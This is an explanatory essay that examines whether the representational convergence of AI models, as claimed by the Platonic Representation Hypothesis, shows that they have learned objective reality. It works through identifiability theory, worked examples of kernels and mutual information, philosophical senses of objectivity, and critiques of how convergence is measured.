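# Whether AI models that learn the same patterns have learned objective reality

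## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence models trained on quite different data often organise what they learn in similar ways. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) give the example of "cat", which models trained only on images and models trained only on text both place closer to "dog" than to "airplane". For some sets of concepts, the researchers could match pictures to words using these similarities alone, without captions.

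*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models resemble one another because they are all recovering the structure of the one world that produced their data. Some people go further and conclude that AI models see the world more objectively than humans do. Judging either idea requires a few terms from machine learning and one from philosophy, "objective", which is hard to define.

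### How a model learns from data

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is noise. A training program gives the network an example with something missing, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of a photograph. The network predicts the missing part, a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was, and the program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes in rules about dogs, for example; whatever the finished model has learned about dogs, it learned because doing so lowered the loss.

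The data-generating process is everything in the world that produces the examples, including people and instruments. For photographs collected from the web, it includes dogs and streets, cameras, and the people who thought a scene worth photographing and posting. The data distribution is the probability of each possible observation under this process. Among web photographs, a dog on a lawn has a high probability and a dog's liver has a very low one, even though every dog has a liver. A new photograph drawn from the same distribution is in-distribution for the model, even if that exact picture never appeared in training, while an X-ray of a dog is out-of-distribution.

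Training directly lowers the average loss over the examples in the dataset. Engineers want a low average loss over future examples, and with enough data the first average becomes a good guide to the second. Huh and colleagues write this second average as an average over "reality", which they use as another name for the data-generating process. The name is convenient but slightly overstates what the process covers. Web photographs, for example, show lawns far more often than livers, and a model could bring its loss on them close to the minimum by learning what people photograph.

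### Representations and how to compare them

When a neural network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value. Researchers usually list the values from one layer as a vector, which is the model's representation of the input. In a modern model, this vector contains thousands of numbers. The model represents two inputs as similar when their vectors point in similar directions. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

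Comparing the vectors of two models directly makes no sense. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that even if engineers run the same algorithm twice on the same data, the random starting numbers will leave "cat" pointing in a different direction each time. The relations between vectors are what survive. Here is a made-up case with only two numbers per vector:

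| | dog | wolf | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, −1) |
| Second model | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

No vector in the top row matches the one below it. The similarity of two inputs within one model is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. In both models, dog and wolf score 0.8, dog and car score 0, and wolf and car score −0.6. The scores match because the second model is the first one rotated by ninety degrees.

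The table of all such pairwise scores is the model's kernel. Its entries are K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where f(x) is the representation of input x and the angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add operation. Representational similarity is the degree to which two models agree on which inputs are similar. Much of the literature calls this "alignment", which means something else in AI safety. Researchers measure representational similarity by comparing the models' kernels. To compare an image model with a text model, they give pictures to one and the pictures' captions to the other. Convergence is an increase in representational similarity as models become larger or more capable.

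Engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps a model do its job. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that philosophers of mind require more. For them, a state that merely varies with some feature of the world does not yet represent that feature. A theory of representation must also explain what makes the state about one thing and not another, and what would count as getting it wrong. Kernels measure encodings in the engineers' sense. A reader who switches to the philosophers' sense partway through an argument will find it more persuasive than it should be.

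### Four separate claims

The argument from similar models to objective models runs through four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Models learn statistical regularities in their training data.
2. Different models learn similar regularities.
3. What the models share is the structure of the world.
4. Models are therefore more objective than people.

Each step needs its own argument. Hardly anyone disputes that models learn regularities, since a language model that predicts unseen text far better than chance must have learned some. It does not follow that different models learn similar ones. Two networks can give the same outputs but encode their inputs differently, and Huh and colleagues grant that a model with a million parameters and one with a billion might detect dogs by different internal means. Similarity therefore has to be measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation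 Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts measurements that show a resemblance, though its extent depends on the measure used.

It is harder to show that shared regularities reflect the structure of the world, because models could be similar for several reasons. Two models trained on the same dataset may both have learned its quirks. Quanta Magazine describes the natural reply, which is that convergence is better evidence when the models learn from different datasets, and better still when they learn from different types of data. Such convergence does strengthen the case, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Ramidi and Scharp accept that text, images, sound and even brain recordings share a structure, but they attribute it to patterns in how humans experience the world, which appear in everything humans write and record. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the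 evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Researchers do sometimes infer from the similarity between models that the models have learned reality. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports on a comparison of scientific models in which the better a model did at its training task, the closer its representation was to the best performer's. The researchers took this to suggest that strong models learn a shared representation of physical reality. They measured the similarity and offered physical reality as an explanation for it. This may be a good explanation, but the best performer is itself a model, and a representation could be close to it without being close to physical reality.

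A model could capture much of the world's structure and be no more objective than a person, since people capture much of it too. Comparing them requires evidence about both on the same questions. It also requires a definition of "objective", which public arguments for trusting chatbots over people tend to omit.

### The hypothesis and the cave

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, holds that neural networks that differ in training task, data and modality (the type of data, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". By a statistical model of reality they mean a representation of how probable events in the world are, singly and in combination. They do not claim that models are more objective than people. In their diagram, a camera turns part of the world, Z, into an image, X, and a description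 of the same scene gives a text, Y. They conjecture that, because X and Y both derive from Z, models of images and models of text will approach the same representation of Z as the models grow and their data and tasks become more varied. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the two kinds of model match "because they're both shadows of the same world".

The shadows come from an allegory in Plato's *The Republic*. Prisoners have been chained since childhood so that they can only face the wall of a cave. A fire behind them casts shadows on the wall from objects that people carry past, and the prisoners mistake the shadows for real objects. One prisoner gets free, climbs out into the daylight and, once his eyes have adjusted, sees real objects and finally the sun.

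In Huh and colleagues' version of Plato's cave, the training data are the shadows, and the models are "recovering ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave". For Plato, the cave stands for the whole visible world, and the climb out leads to what only the intellect can reach. On his terms, a model with a perfect representation of the physical world would still be inside the cave. Huh and colleagues are aware of this difference, and in a footnote they mention scholars who read the allegory as rejecting any true state of the world. They suggest that one could instead treat the probability distribution itself as the Platonic reality.

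That footnote matters because the hypothesis has a modest reading and a bold one. On the modest reading, which Landau and Keren set out, models are approaching a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but what that is remains an open question. On the bold reading, they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the bold reading when they relate their idea to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that science is closing in on the truth. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between models is equally consistent with the weaker conclusion that large datasets lead models to similar useful structures.

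Ramidi and Scharp divide the claim more finely, into five theses: that representations share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures what is fundamental in reality. One thesis can be true without another. Accuracy could rise while the amount of shared structure stayed the same, and a structure can be accurate without being fundamental, as a good map of bus routes is. Ramidi and Scharp think Huh and colleagues defend all five without really distinguishing them. That criticism is fair to the cave passage but less fair to the mathematical part of the paper, which works with an openly idealised world and offers its result as one candidate for what the models converge to.

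### Three senses of "objective"

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and argues that none reduces to another. Three broad senses are relevant to AI models.

One meaning of "objective" is true of a world that does not depend on minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls this faithfulness to facts. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on either of them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described how people arrive at this idea in three steps. First, they realise that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. Next, they realise that these things also act on each other and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their real nature need not resemble their appearance. Finally, they try to form a conception of that nature from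 no perspective at all, which Nagel called a "view from nowhere". The encyclopedia considers the prospects of science ever providing such a view fairly slim.

Douglas leaves knowledge that is independent of all human knowers out of her eight senses of objectivity because, she says, nobody can check for it. She allows in passing that this might change if people met non-human knowers and compared notes with them. Language models learned from what people wrote, so comparing notes with them is partly comparing notes with other people. AI models can still look like the knowers Douglas describes, which may be part of the appeal of the argument that they have learned objective reality.

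A different sense of objectivity is agreement among observers, which Douglas calls concordant objectivity. It exists when competent observers give the same report without discussing it first. Representational similarity between models is similar, but it compares the models' kernels instead of observers' reports.

People also call someone objective if they are free of personal bias. Douglas describes the core of this sense as a ban on using values in place of evidence, so wanting something to be true never counts as a reason to believe it. Machines such as thermometers seem to meet this standard because they have no preferences about the result. Historians of science use the term "mechanical objectivity" when a fixed routine replaces human discretion, but the routine can still reflect the choices of the people who designed it. For example, a multiple-choice test gets the same mark no matter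 who grades it, but every mark still depends on the views of the people who wrote the questions and the answer key.

Douglas quotes the historian Lorraine Daston on how effortlessly people pass between these senses, from the objective truth of a claim to the objective procedure behind it and then to the objective manner of the researcher. Someone arguing that AI is objective can make the same slide by treating agreement between models as truth, then adding that a machine has no personal motive.

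The prisoners in Plato's cave can all agree and still be wrong. Plato supposes that the cave has an echo, so that when one of the carriers speaks, the sound comes back off the wall in front of the prisoners. Every prisoner would think that the passing shadow had spoken, though none of them has anything to gain from the answer. They would all be wrong, and so would a thousand more prisoners in the same position. Douglas calls this danger a "group illusion" and says that better evidence would come from several methods of inquiry that reach the same result and do not share a source of error. The prisoners all rely on the same wall and the same echo. A model of images and a model of text are better placed because their data differ in kind, but people took the photographs and wrote the text, so anything that people consistently overlook will be missing from both.

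## What training can recover from data

A training program scores a model's predictions only against recorded data, so how much of the world the model can recover depends on what the data preserve and which predictions score best.

### Where the loss is lowest

For language models and many others, the loss is the cross-entropy. Write p(x) for the probability of an observation x under the data distribution, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is

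H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. The loss on a single observation is −ln q(x), which is zero if the model was certain of it and large if the model gave it a low probability. The average splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution, q, is from the data distribution, p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the loss reaches its minimum, H(p), exactly when the model reproduces the data distribution.

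Suppose the web pages in a dataset complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80 percent of the time and "Sydney" 20 percent of the time. A model that gives each city a probability of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69 on the missing word. A model that gives Canberra 95 percent has a loss of 0.64, and one that gives it 80 percent has the lowest possible loss, 0.50. The 95 percent model is closer to the truth about Australia than the 80 percent model, but its loss is higher. If the proportions were reversed, training would favour Sydney.

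Real text helps more because the surrounding words indicate what kind of page it is. An atlas almost always names Canberra as Australia's capital, and a model can learn to make different predictions for atlases and careless forum posts. To do that well, it may have to encode which answer is correct. But the loss only measures how well the model predicts what people wrote.

In practice, training stops somewhat above the minimum loss, and a model close to that minimum can still be badly wrong about the data. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, studied models trained to fill in hidden parts of each example from the rest. Suppose a dataset mixes computer code with prose. A few visible lines show which of the two a page contains, and after that the overall share of code in the dataset barely affects the best guess. A model can therefore have a large error in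 its estimate of that share and still have a nearly perfect loss. Cai and Shi prove that when the visible part is always large enough to identify the type of page, the extra loss from such an error shrinks exponentially as the visible part grows, while the error stays the same size. The remedy is to include some examples with little or nothing visible, so the model must rely on the overall proportions.

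### From hidden events to a kernel

A model that matches the data distribution could still encode its inputs in many ways. Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that, in an idealised world, models of different kinds of data should end up with the same kernel.

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of separate events, z₁ to z_T, drawn from an unknown probability distribution P(Z). Nobody sees the events directly. An observation function turns each event into a record, such as a patch of pixels or a word. They assume that this function is one-to-one, meaning that an event always gives the same record and no two events share one.

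To measure co-occurrence, take all pairs of records within some fixed time of each other. Let P(a, b) be the share of those pairs that consist of a and b, and let P(a) be the overall frequency of a in those pairs.

The model in the derivation is a contrastive learner. It learns to distinguish positive pairs, which are two records from nearby times, from negative pairs, which are two records picked independently. The model gives each record a vector f(a) and scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors, ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩, which is the pair's entry in the kernel. Training pushes this score towards the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive.

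Those odds follow from Bayes' rule. The pair (a, b) has probability P(a, b) among positive pairs and P(a)P(b) among negative ones, so the best possible score is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

The constant c depends only on the ratio of positive to negative pairs in training. The logarithm before it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. At the lowest loss, the model's kernel is therefore the table of PMIs, shifted by a constant.

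One-to-one observation renames the hidden events without changing any probabilities. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals the PMI of the two events behind them, and so does the PMI of the two corresponding words. A model of pictures and a model of words must then reach the same kernel, up to the constant.

A world with only two events, rain and sunshine, shows how the numbers work. The weather tends to persist, so nearby pairs have these probabilities:

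| | rain | sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| sunshine | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each event has a frequency of 0.5, so every pair would have a probability of 0.25 if the events were independent. The PMI of rain with rain is ln(0.4/0.25) = ln 1.6 = 0.47, and the PMI of sunshine with sunshine is the same. The PMI of rain with sunshine is ln(0.1/0.25) = ln 0.4 = −0.92. If a camera records the events as grey and bright pixels and a diarist records them as "wet" and "dry", both sets of records give these same values.

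The constant c also affects whether any vectors can produce the scores. Without it, the products would have to equal the PMIs, which is impossible because two vectors whose products with themselves are 0.47 cannot have a product of −0.92 with each other. But if the program shows five positive pairs for every four negative ones, c is ln 1.25, or 0.22, and the scores become 0.69 and −0.69. A model can then represent each record with a single number, 0.83 for rain and −0.83 for sunshine. Another model might swap the signs and still have the same kernel. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists in larger worlds if the PMIs between different events lie close enough together.

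They also tried the idea on colours. They computed the PMIs of pixel colours that occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. Both sources placed the colours in roughly the same layout as a standard map of human colour perception. This is good evidence that co-occurrence can carry the same structure in pictures and in text. But because that map describes how colours look to people, the test can't separate the structure of light from the structure of human vision.

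*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives reasons to doubt that the derivation explains the behaviour of real models. Different datasets may have different PMI tables. Real representations contain at most about 4,000 numbers, whereas the table would cover billions of items, and there is no known evidence that it compresses that far. Many contrastive models also adjust the scale of their scores during training, which changes the solution. Finally, large language models are not contrastive learners, so it is unclear how PMI relates to them. These objections weaken the derivation as an account of current models, but its logic still holds for the idealised world, where it depends mainly on the assumption that observation is one-to-one.

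### When the camera cannot tell two events apart

Suppose that sunshine is really two events, warm sunshine and cold sunshine, each with a frequency of 0.25. The camera records both as bright pixels. Here are two worlds that differ in how warm and cold sunshine follow one another:

| Nearby pair | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| warm, warm | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| cold, cold | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| warm, cold | 0.02 | 0.10 |
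| cold, warm | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total, which the camera records as bright, bright | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In World A, a warm sunny spell usually stays warm. In World B, the temperature changes at random while the sun shines. Warm sunshine has a PMI of 1.06 with itself in World A and 0.47 in World B. In both worlds, rain pairs equally often with warm and cold sunshine, so the camera's table is the same as in the two-event world. If the weather at each moment depends only on the moment before, a film of any length has the same probabilities in both worlds, so even a model with the lowest possible loss on the film would have learned nothing about temperature.

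If a diarist described the same events as the film but never mentioned temperature, a model of the diary and a model of the film would have identical kernels, and both would lack information about temperature. If the diarist then started to write "warm" and "cold", the text model would recover more of the world, but its kernel would become less like the film model's. So two models can match because their data lost the same information, and improving one can make them match less.

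Huh and colleagues concede that their argument strictly holds only if observation is one-to-one, with no information lost and no randomness added. They ask whether language can really describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". As a starting point for a better version, they suggest that two models converge only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. Researchers would have to measure how low that limit is for real pictures and captions. The limit also doesn't measure what both inputs lack, such as temperature, which is missing from both the film and the first diary.

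### What unlimited data would settle

The camera example fails a condition that statisticians call identifiability. An account of how data arise is identifiable if different versions of it always give different data distributions, so that unlimited data would single out one version. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with a coin. Enough tosses of a real coin reveal its probability of heads. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by picking a number from a bell curve and reporting heads if the number is positive. A bell curve with mean 1 and spread 2 gives heads 69 percent of the time, and so does one with mean 5 and spread 10. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio of mean to spread, so even a billion tosses would reveal only that ratio, not the mean or the spread.

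In machine learning, the unknowns are usually hidden factors such as an object's position or the lighting in a scene. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering such factors when they vary independently of one another. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, and the factors do not follow bell curves, ICA can recover them up to their order, sign and scale. But photographs are not weighted sums of position and lighting, and ICA cannot recover the factors from general nonlinear mixtures. Georges Darmois published the construction behind this result in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended it slightly in 1999.

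Infinitely many pairs of independent factors can fit the same data, as people's heights and weights show. One factor could be height, and the other a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so the two factors are independent, and together they reproduce the data exactly. Weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight would work equally well, as would a pair that starts from a blend of height and weight. The data alone therefore can't identify the true pair. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes this impossibility as the reason researchers looked for extra assumptions.

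*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a related result for models meant to give each real factor its own place in the representation. Any set of two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the observations have the same distribution. The researchers then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, on seven image datasets for which they knew the true factors. Random starting numbers and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the models that separated the factors well without looking at the true factors.

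These impossibility results assume that each example is independent of the others, as in a shuffled pile of photographs. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that data ordered in time, such as video, can be much more informative. The factors must be independent of each other across every delay as well as at each moment, and most scrambled versions of them fail that test. Knowing something else about each example, such as its country of origin, can help in the same way. Even then, recovery depends on assumptions about how the factors behave.

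### Matching another model and matching the world

Language models do have a positive theorem. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute a vector f(x) for a context x and hold a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), a form that covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. For any two words y₁ and y₂,

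ln [q(y₁|x) / q(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x).

If two models make identical predictions, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Each pair of words gives one linear equation connecting the two models' vectors for x. With as many independent equations as there are numbers in f(x), the solution is f′(x) = M f(x), with the same matrix M for every context, so each model's representations are a linear map of the other's. GPT-2 has plenty of equations because its vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and its vectors have far fewer numbers.

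This strong result does not quite give the convergence that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes, because a linear map can stretch a representation as well as rotate it, and stretching changes the kernel. The theorem also requires identical predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that almost identical predictions are not enough. They constructed pairs of models that both give nearly all the probability to the same answer but arrange the remaining answers differently. As the models become more confident, the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero, yet no linear map connects their representations. They saw a similar mismatch in real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations,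 so larger models may avoid the problem for reasons the theorem does not cover.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem compares models with each other. Identifiability theory usually compares a learned representation with the true factors instead, as Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name the two properties separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Statistical identifiability means that training yields the same representation every time, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that this representation also matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Two models of the weather film could have the first property without the second, because temperature would be missing from both.

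Researchers have also proved structural results, always with assumptions about how the data is generated. Reizinger and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy recovers the true factors up to a linear map. They assume that there are finitely many classes, that the factors of each example scatter around the centre of its class in a particular pattern, and that different factors always produce different observations. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves a comparable result for models that predict one part of the data from another, if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution or its equivalent on a sphere. Nelson and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the process that turns them into data doesn't distort distances much.

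Such theorems explain how training could recover real structure, and there is some evidence that they apply beyond toy worlds. Reizinger and colleagues found that simple linear readouts could extract stand-ins for real factors from models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But nobody can confirm the theorems' assumptions from the training data alone. Nelson and colleagues say that checking the main condition of one earlier theorem would require access to the true factors, which the model was supposed to find.

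Their own work applied this to microscope images of cells, which vary with the biology but also with the microscope, the laboratory and the day's experiment. Because the instruments help generate the data, a large model trained on such images had learned about them as well as about cells. It had also mixed these influences together. The researchers applied ICA to the model's representations and then trained classifiers to detect whether someone had switched off a particular gene. On experimental plates that the classifiers had not seen, the range of scores across six genes rose from 0.66–0.80 to 0.71–0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

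A little outside information can remove a lot of ambiguity. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried to link different models' representations by matching their overall distributions. On real data, this did not reveal which item in one model corresponded to which item in the other, but the method worked when they supplied the correct partner for as little as 1 percent of the items. Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to words without captions, but only for some sets of concepts, which suggests that the ambiguity is worse in some cases than in others.

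### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A trained network ends up with one hypothesis even when many fit the data equally well. Huh and colleagues note that neural networks tend towards simple fits even if engineers do nothing to encourage it, and they conjecture that the tendency is stronger in larger networks. This preference for simplicity can determine which hypothesis a network learns.

Preferring simpler models makes sense because a complicated fit often follows accidents of the training sample and then predicts new data badly, so simpler models tend to do better in-distribution. This does not help to choose between World A and World B, which give the same predictions for every future film. The simplest account of the film summarizes it perfectly with two kinds of weather and no temperature, but that account is false in both worlds.

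Locatello and colleagues argue that a preference built into the model only selects a solution. The selected solution is the true one only if the process that produced the data happens to suit that preference. Huh and colleagues suggest that this condition holds, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. The laws may well be simple, but web pages are far removed from them, and the shortest description of what people post need not resemble the laws at all.

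Simplicity also depends on how one describes the options. For the simulated coin, a statistician would probably choose a bell curve with a spread of 1 and a mean of 0.5, because a spread of 1 is conventional. The computer may have used a spread of 10 and a mean of 5, which would fit the data equally well. Similar ties can arise between explanations that disagree about which of two things causes the other.

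If all networks are biased toward simple explanations, they will tend to learn the same one when several fit the data equally well, whether or not it is true. Every model trained on the weather film could wrongly sort the weather into two kinds, and training bigger models on more film would make them match more closely without correcting the mistake. A thermometer next to the camera would reveal it within days.

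## How far models converge, and how it is measured

Theory doesn't settle how similar real models are, so researchers have to compare the models' kernels. They can reduce two kernels to one similarity score in several ways. By some of these measures, image models and text models become steadily more alike as they improve, but by others they hardly do.

### Two ways to compare kernels

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at which items each model places closest together. Take n items and choose a small number k. For each item i, list the k items that the first model represents as most similar to it, N₁(i), and do the same for the second model, N₂(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

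score = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

Here is a made-up case with five items and k = 2, with the nearest neighbour listed first:

| Item | Image model | Text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 1 of 2 |
| sofa | cat, car | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |
| car | sofa, dog | dog, sofa | 2 of 2 |

The shares are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the score is 0.8. The order within each list doesn't affect the score. With k = 1, only wolf, cat and sofa keep the same neighbour, so the score drops to 0.6.

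A score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence here than it would be with more items, because two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average by chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, and each model picks two of them. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours picked for each item and n is the number of items. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, it is only about 0.01.

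Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables instead. Centring a kernel means subtracting from each entry the averages of its row and column, then adding back the average of the whole table. If K and L are the two centred kernels,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. The result is 1 if the centred tables are proportional. Rotating a model's vectors, or enlarging them all by the same factor, leaves it unchanged.

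CKA is the stricter measure, because two models' similarities must match for distant pairs as well as close ones. Huh and colleagues doubt that distant pairs always need to match, since the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the neighbour score for their main results after they tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. To their credit, they published the results for both measures and several others.

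### The measurements from 2024

Huh and colleagues tested 78 image models on 19 classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 percent of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed neighbour scores within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models in the groups that solved more tasks resembled one another more.

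The models also varied in ways other than capability, though. Sixty of the 78 were fairly small networks trained by contrastive learning, many of them on artificial images. Some of the weak models may have differed from one another because they were trained on different images.

The comparison between language and vision is more relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because the models were trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

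The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. Better image models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched best, as expected of an image model trained on captioned pictures. Language models more similar to DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

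The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, a picture and its caption therefore shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, about 16 times as many as chance would give. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of "major differences left to explain".

They did find that longer captions raised the score, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what the image model can detect. To test this, they took a set of pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths.

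### How size alone can raise a score

Large networks can look more alike than small ones even without any shared structure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this to their greater width (how many numbers a network uses for each representation) and depth (how many layers it has).

Width can inflate CKA scores. Suppose two networks give every item a long vector of random numbers. Such vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so each network's kernel has large entries where an item is compared with itself and small ones everywhere else. The two kernels are therefore similar and get a high CKA score, although neither contains any information about the items.

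For random vectors of d numbers and a sample of n items, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers per vector, that is 0.8. Real representations are less scattered than random ones, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with vector length, or width. When Gröger and colleagues compared image models on a fixed set of 1,024 pictures, the chance level rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. They also prove that when two models do share something, CKA can still approach 1 as the vectors get longer and the sample size stays fixed, however weak the true similarity is.

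The neighbour score is much safer in this respect because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width at all.

Deeper networks can score higher by chance because researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one involves 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of ten. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks and found that the highest CKA rose as they added layers. Larger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth add up, and a plot of raw scores against model size can show convergence where there is none.

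Their correction uses shuffling:

1. Compute the score for the real pairs of pictures and captions, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and repeat the entire calculation, with the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Do this at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

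For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 and a raw score of 0.20 becomes zero. A perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling before searching the layers is important because correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score would bring back the inflation from depth.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, following the 2024 procedure. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability:

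| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Distance left after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removed most of the evidence that global similarity, which is measured across all pairs of inputs, grows as language models improve. It left the trend in neighbours almost unchanged. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

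Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. After correction, it showed no similarity. Models therefore seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. A test with video models gave a similar pattern, although only the larger ones showed a clear trend in neighbours.

In the proposed "Aristotelian" alternative to the Platonic hypothesis, named after Plato's student, models converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. This is a weaker claim than convergence on the whole kernel, which records the similarity between every pair of inputs. Two models with identical kernels would have identical neighbours for each input, but models can share those neighbours and still arrange everything else differently.

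### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Being among an item's ten nearest neighbours means little if there are few candidates. In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, and a language model can find a caption that names the same make of car. Both are good matches, but the caption belongs to a different picture. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the neighbour score might be very different in a larger collection.

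They kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as the items to test, but let each model search for neighbours in much larger collections, up to 15 million pictures with captions. They first removed near-duplicates, which would have given both models an easy match. For DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA with three billion parameters, the scores were:

| Candidates | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
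| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

At 15 million, fewer than one in ten of the items would have even a single shared neighbour in its two lists of ten.

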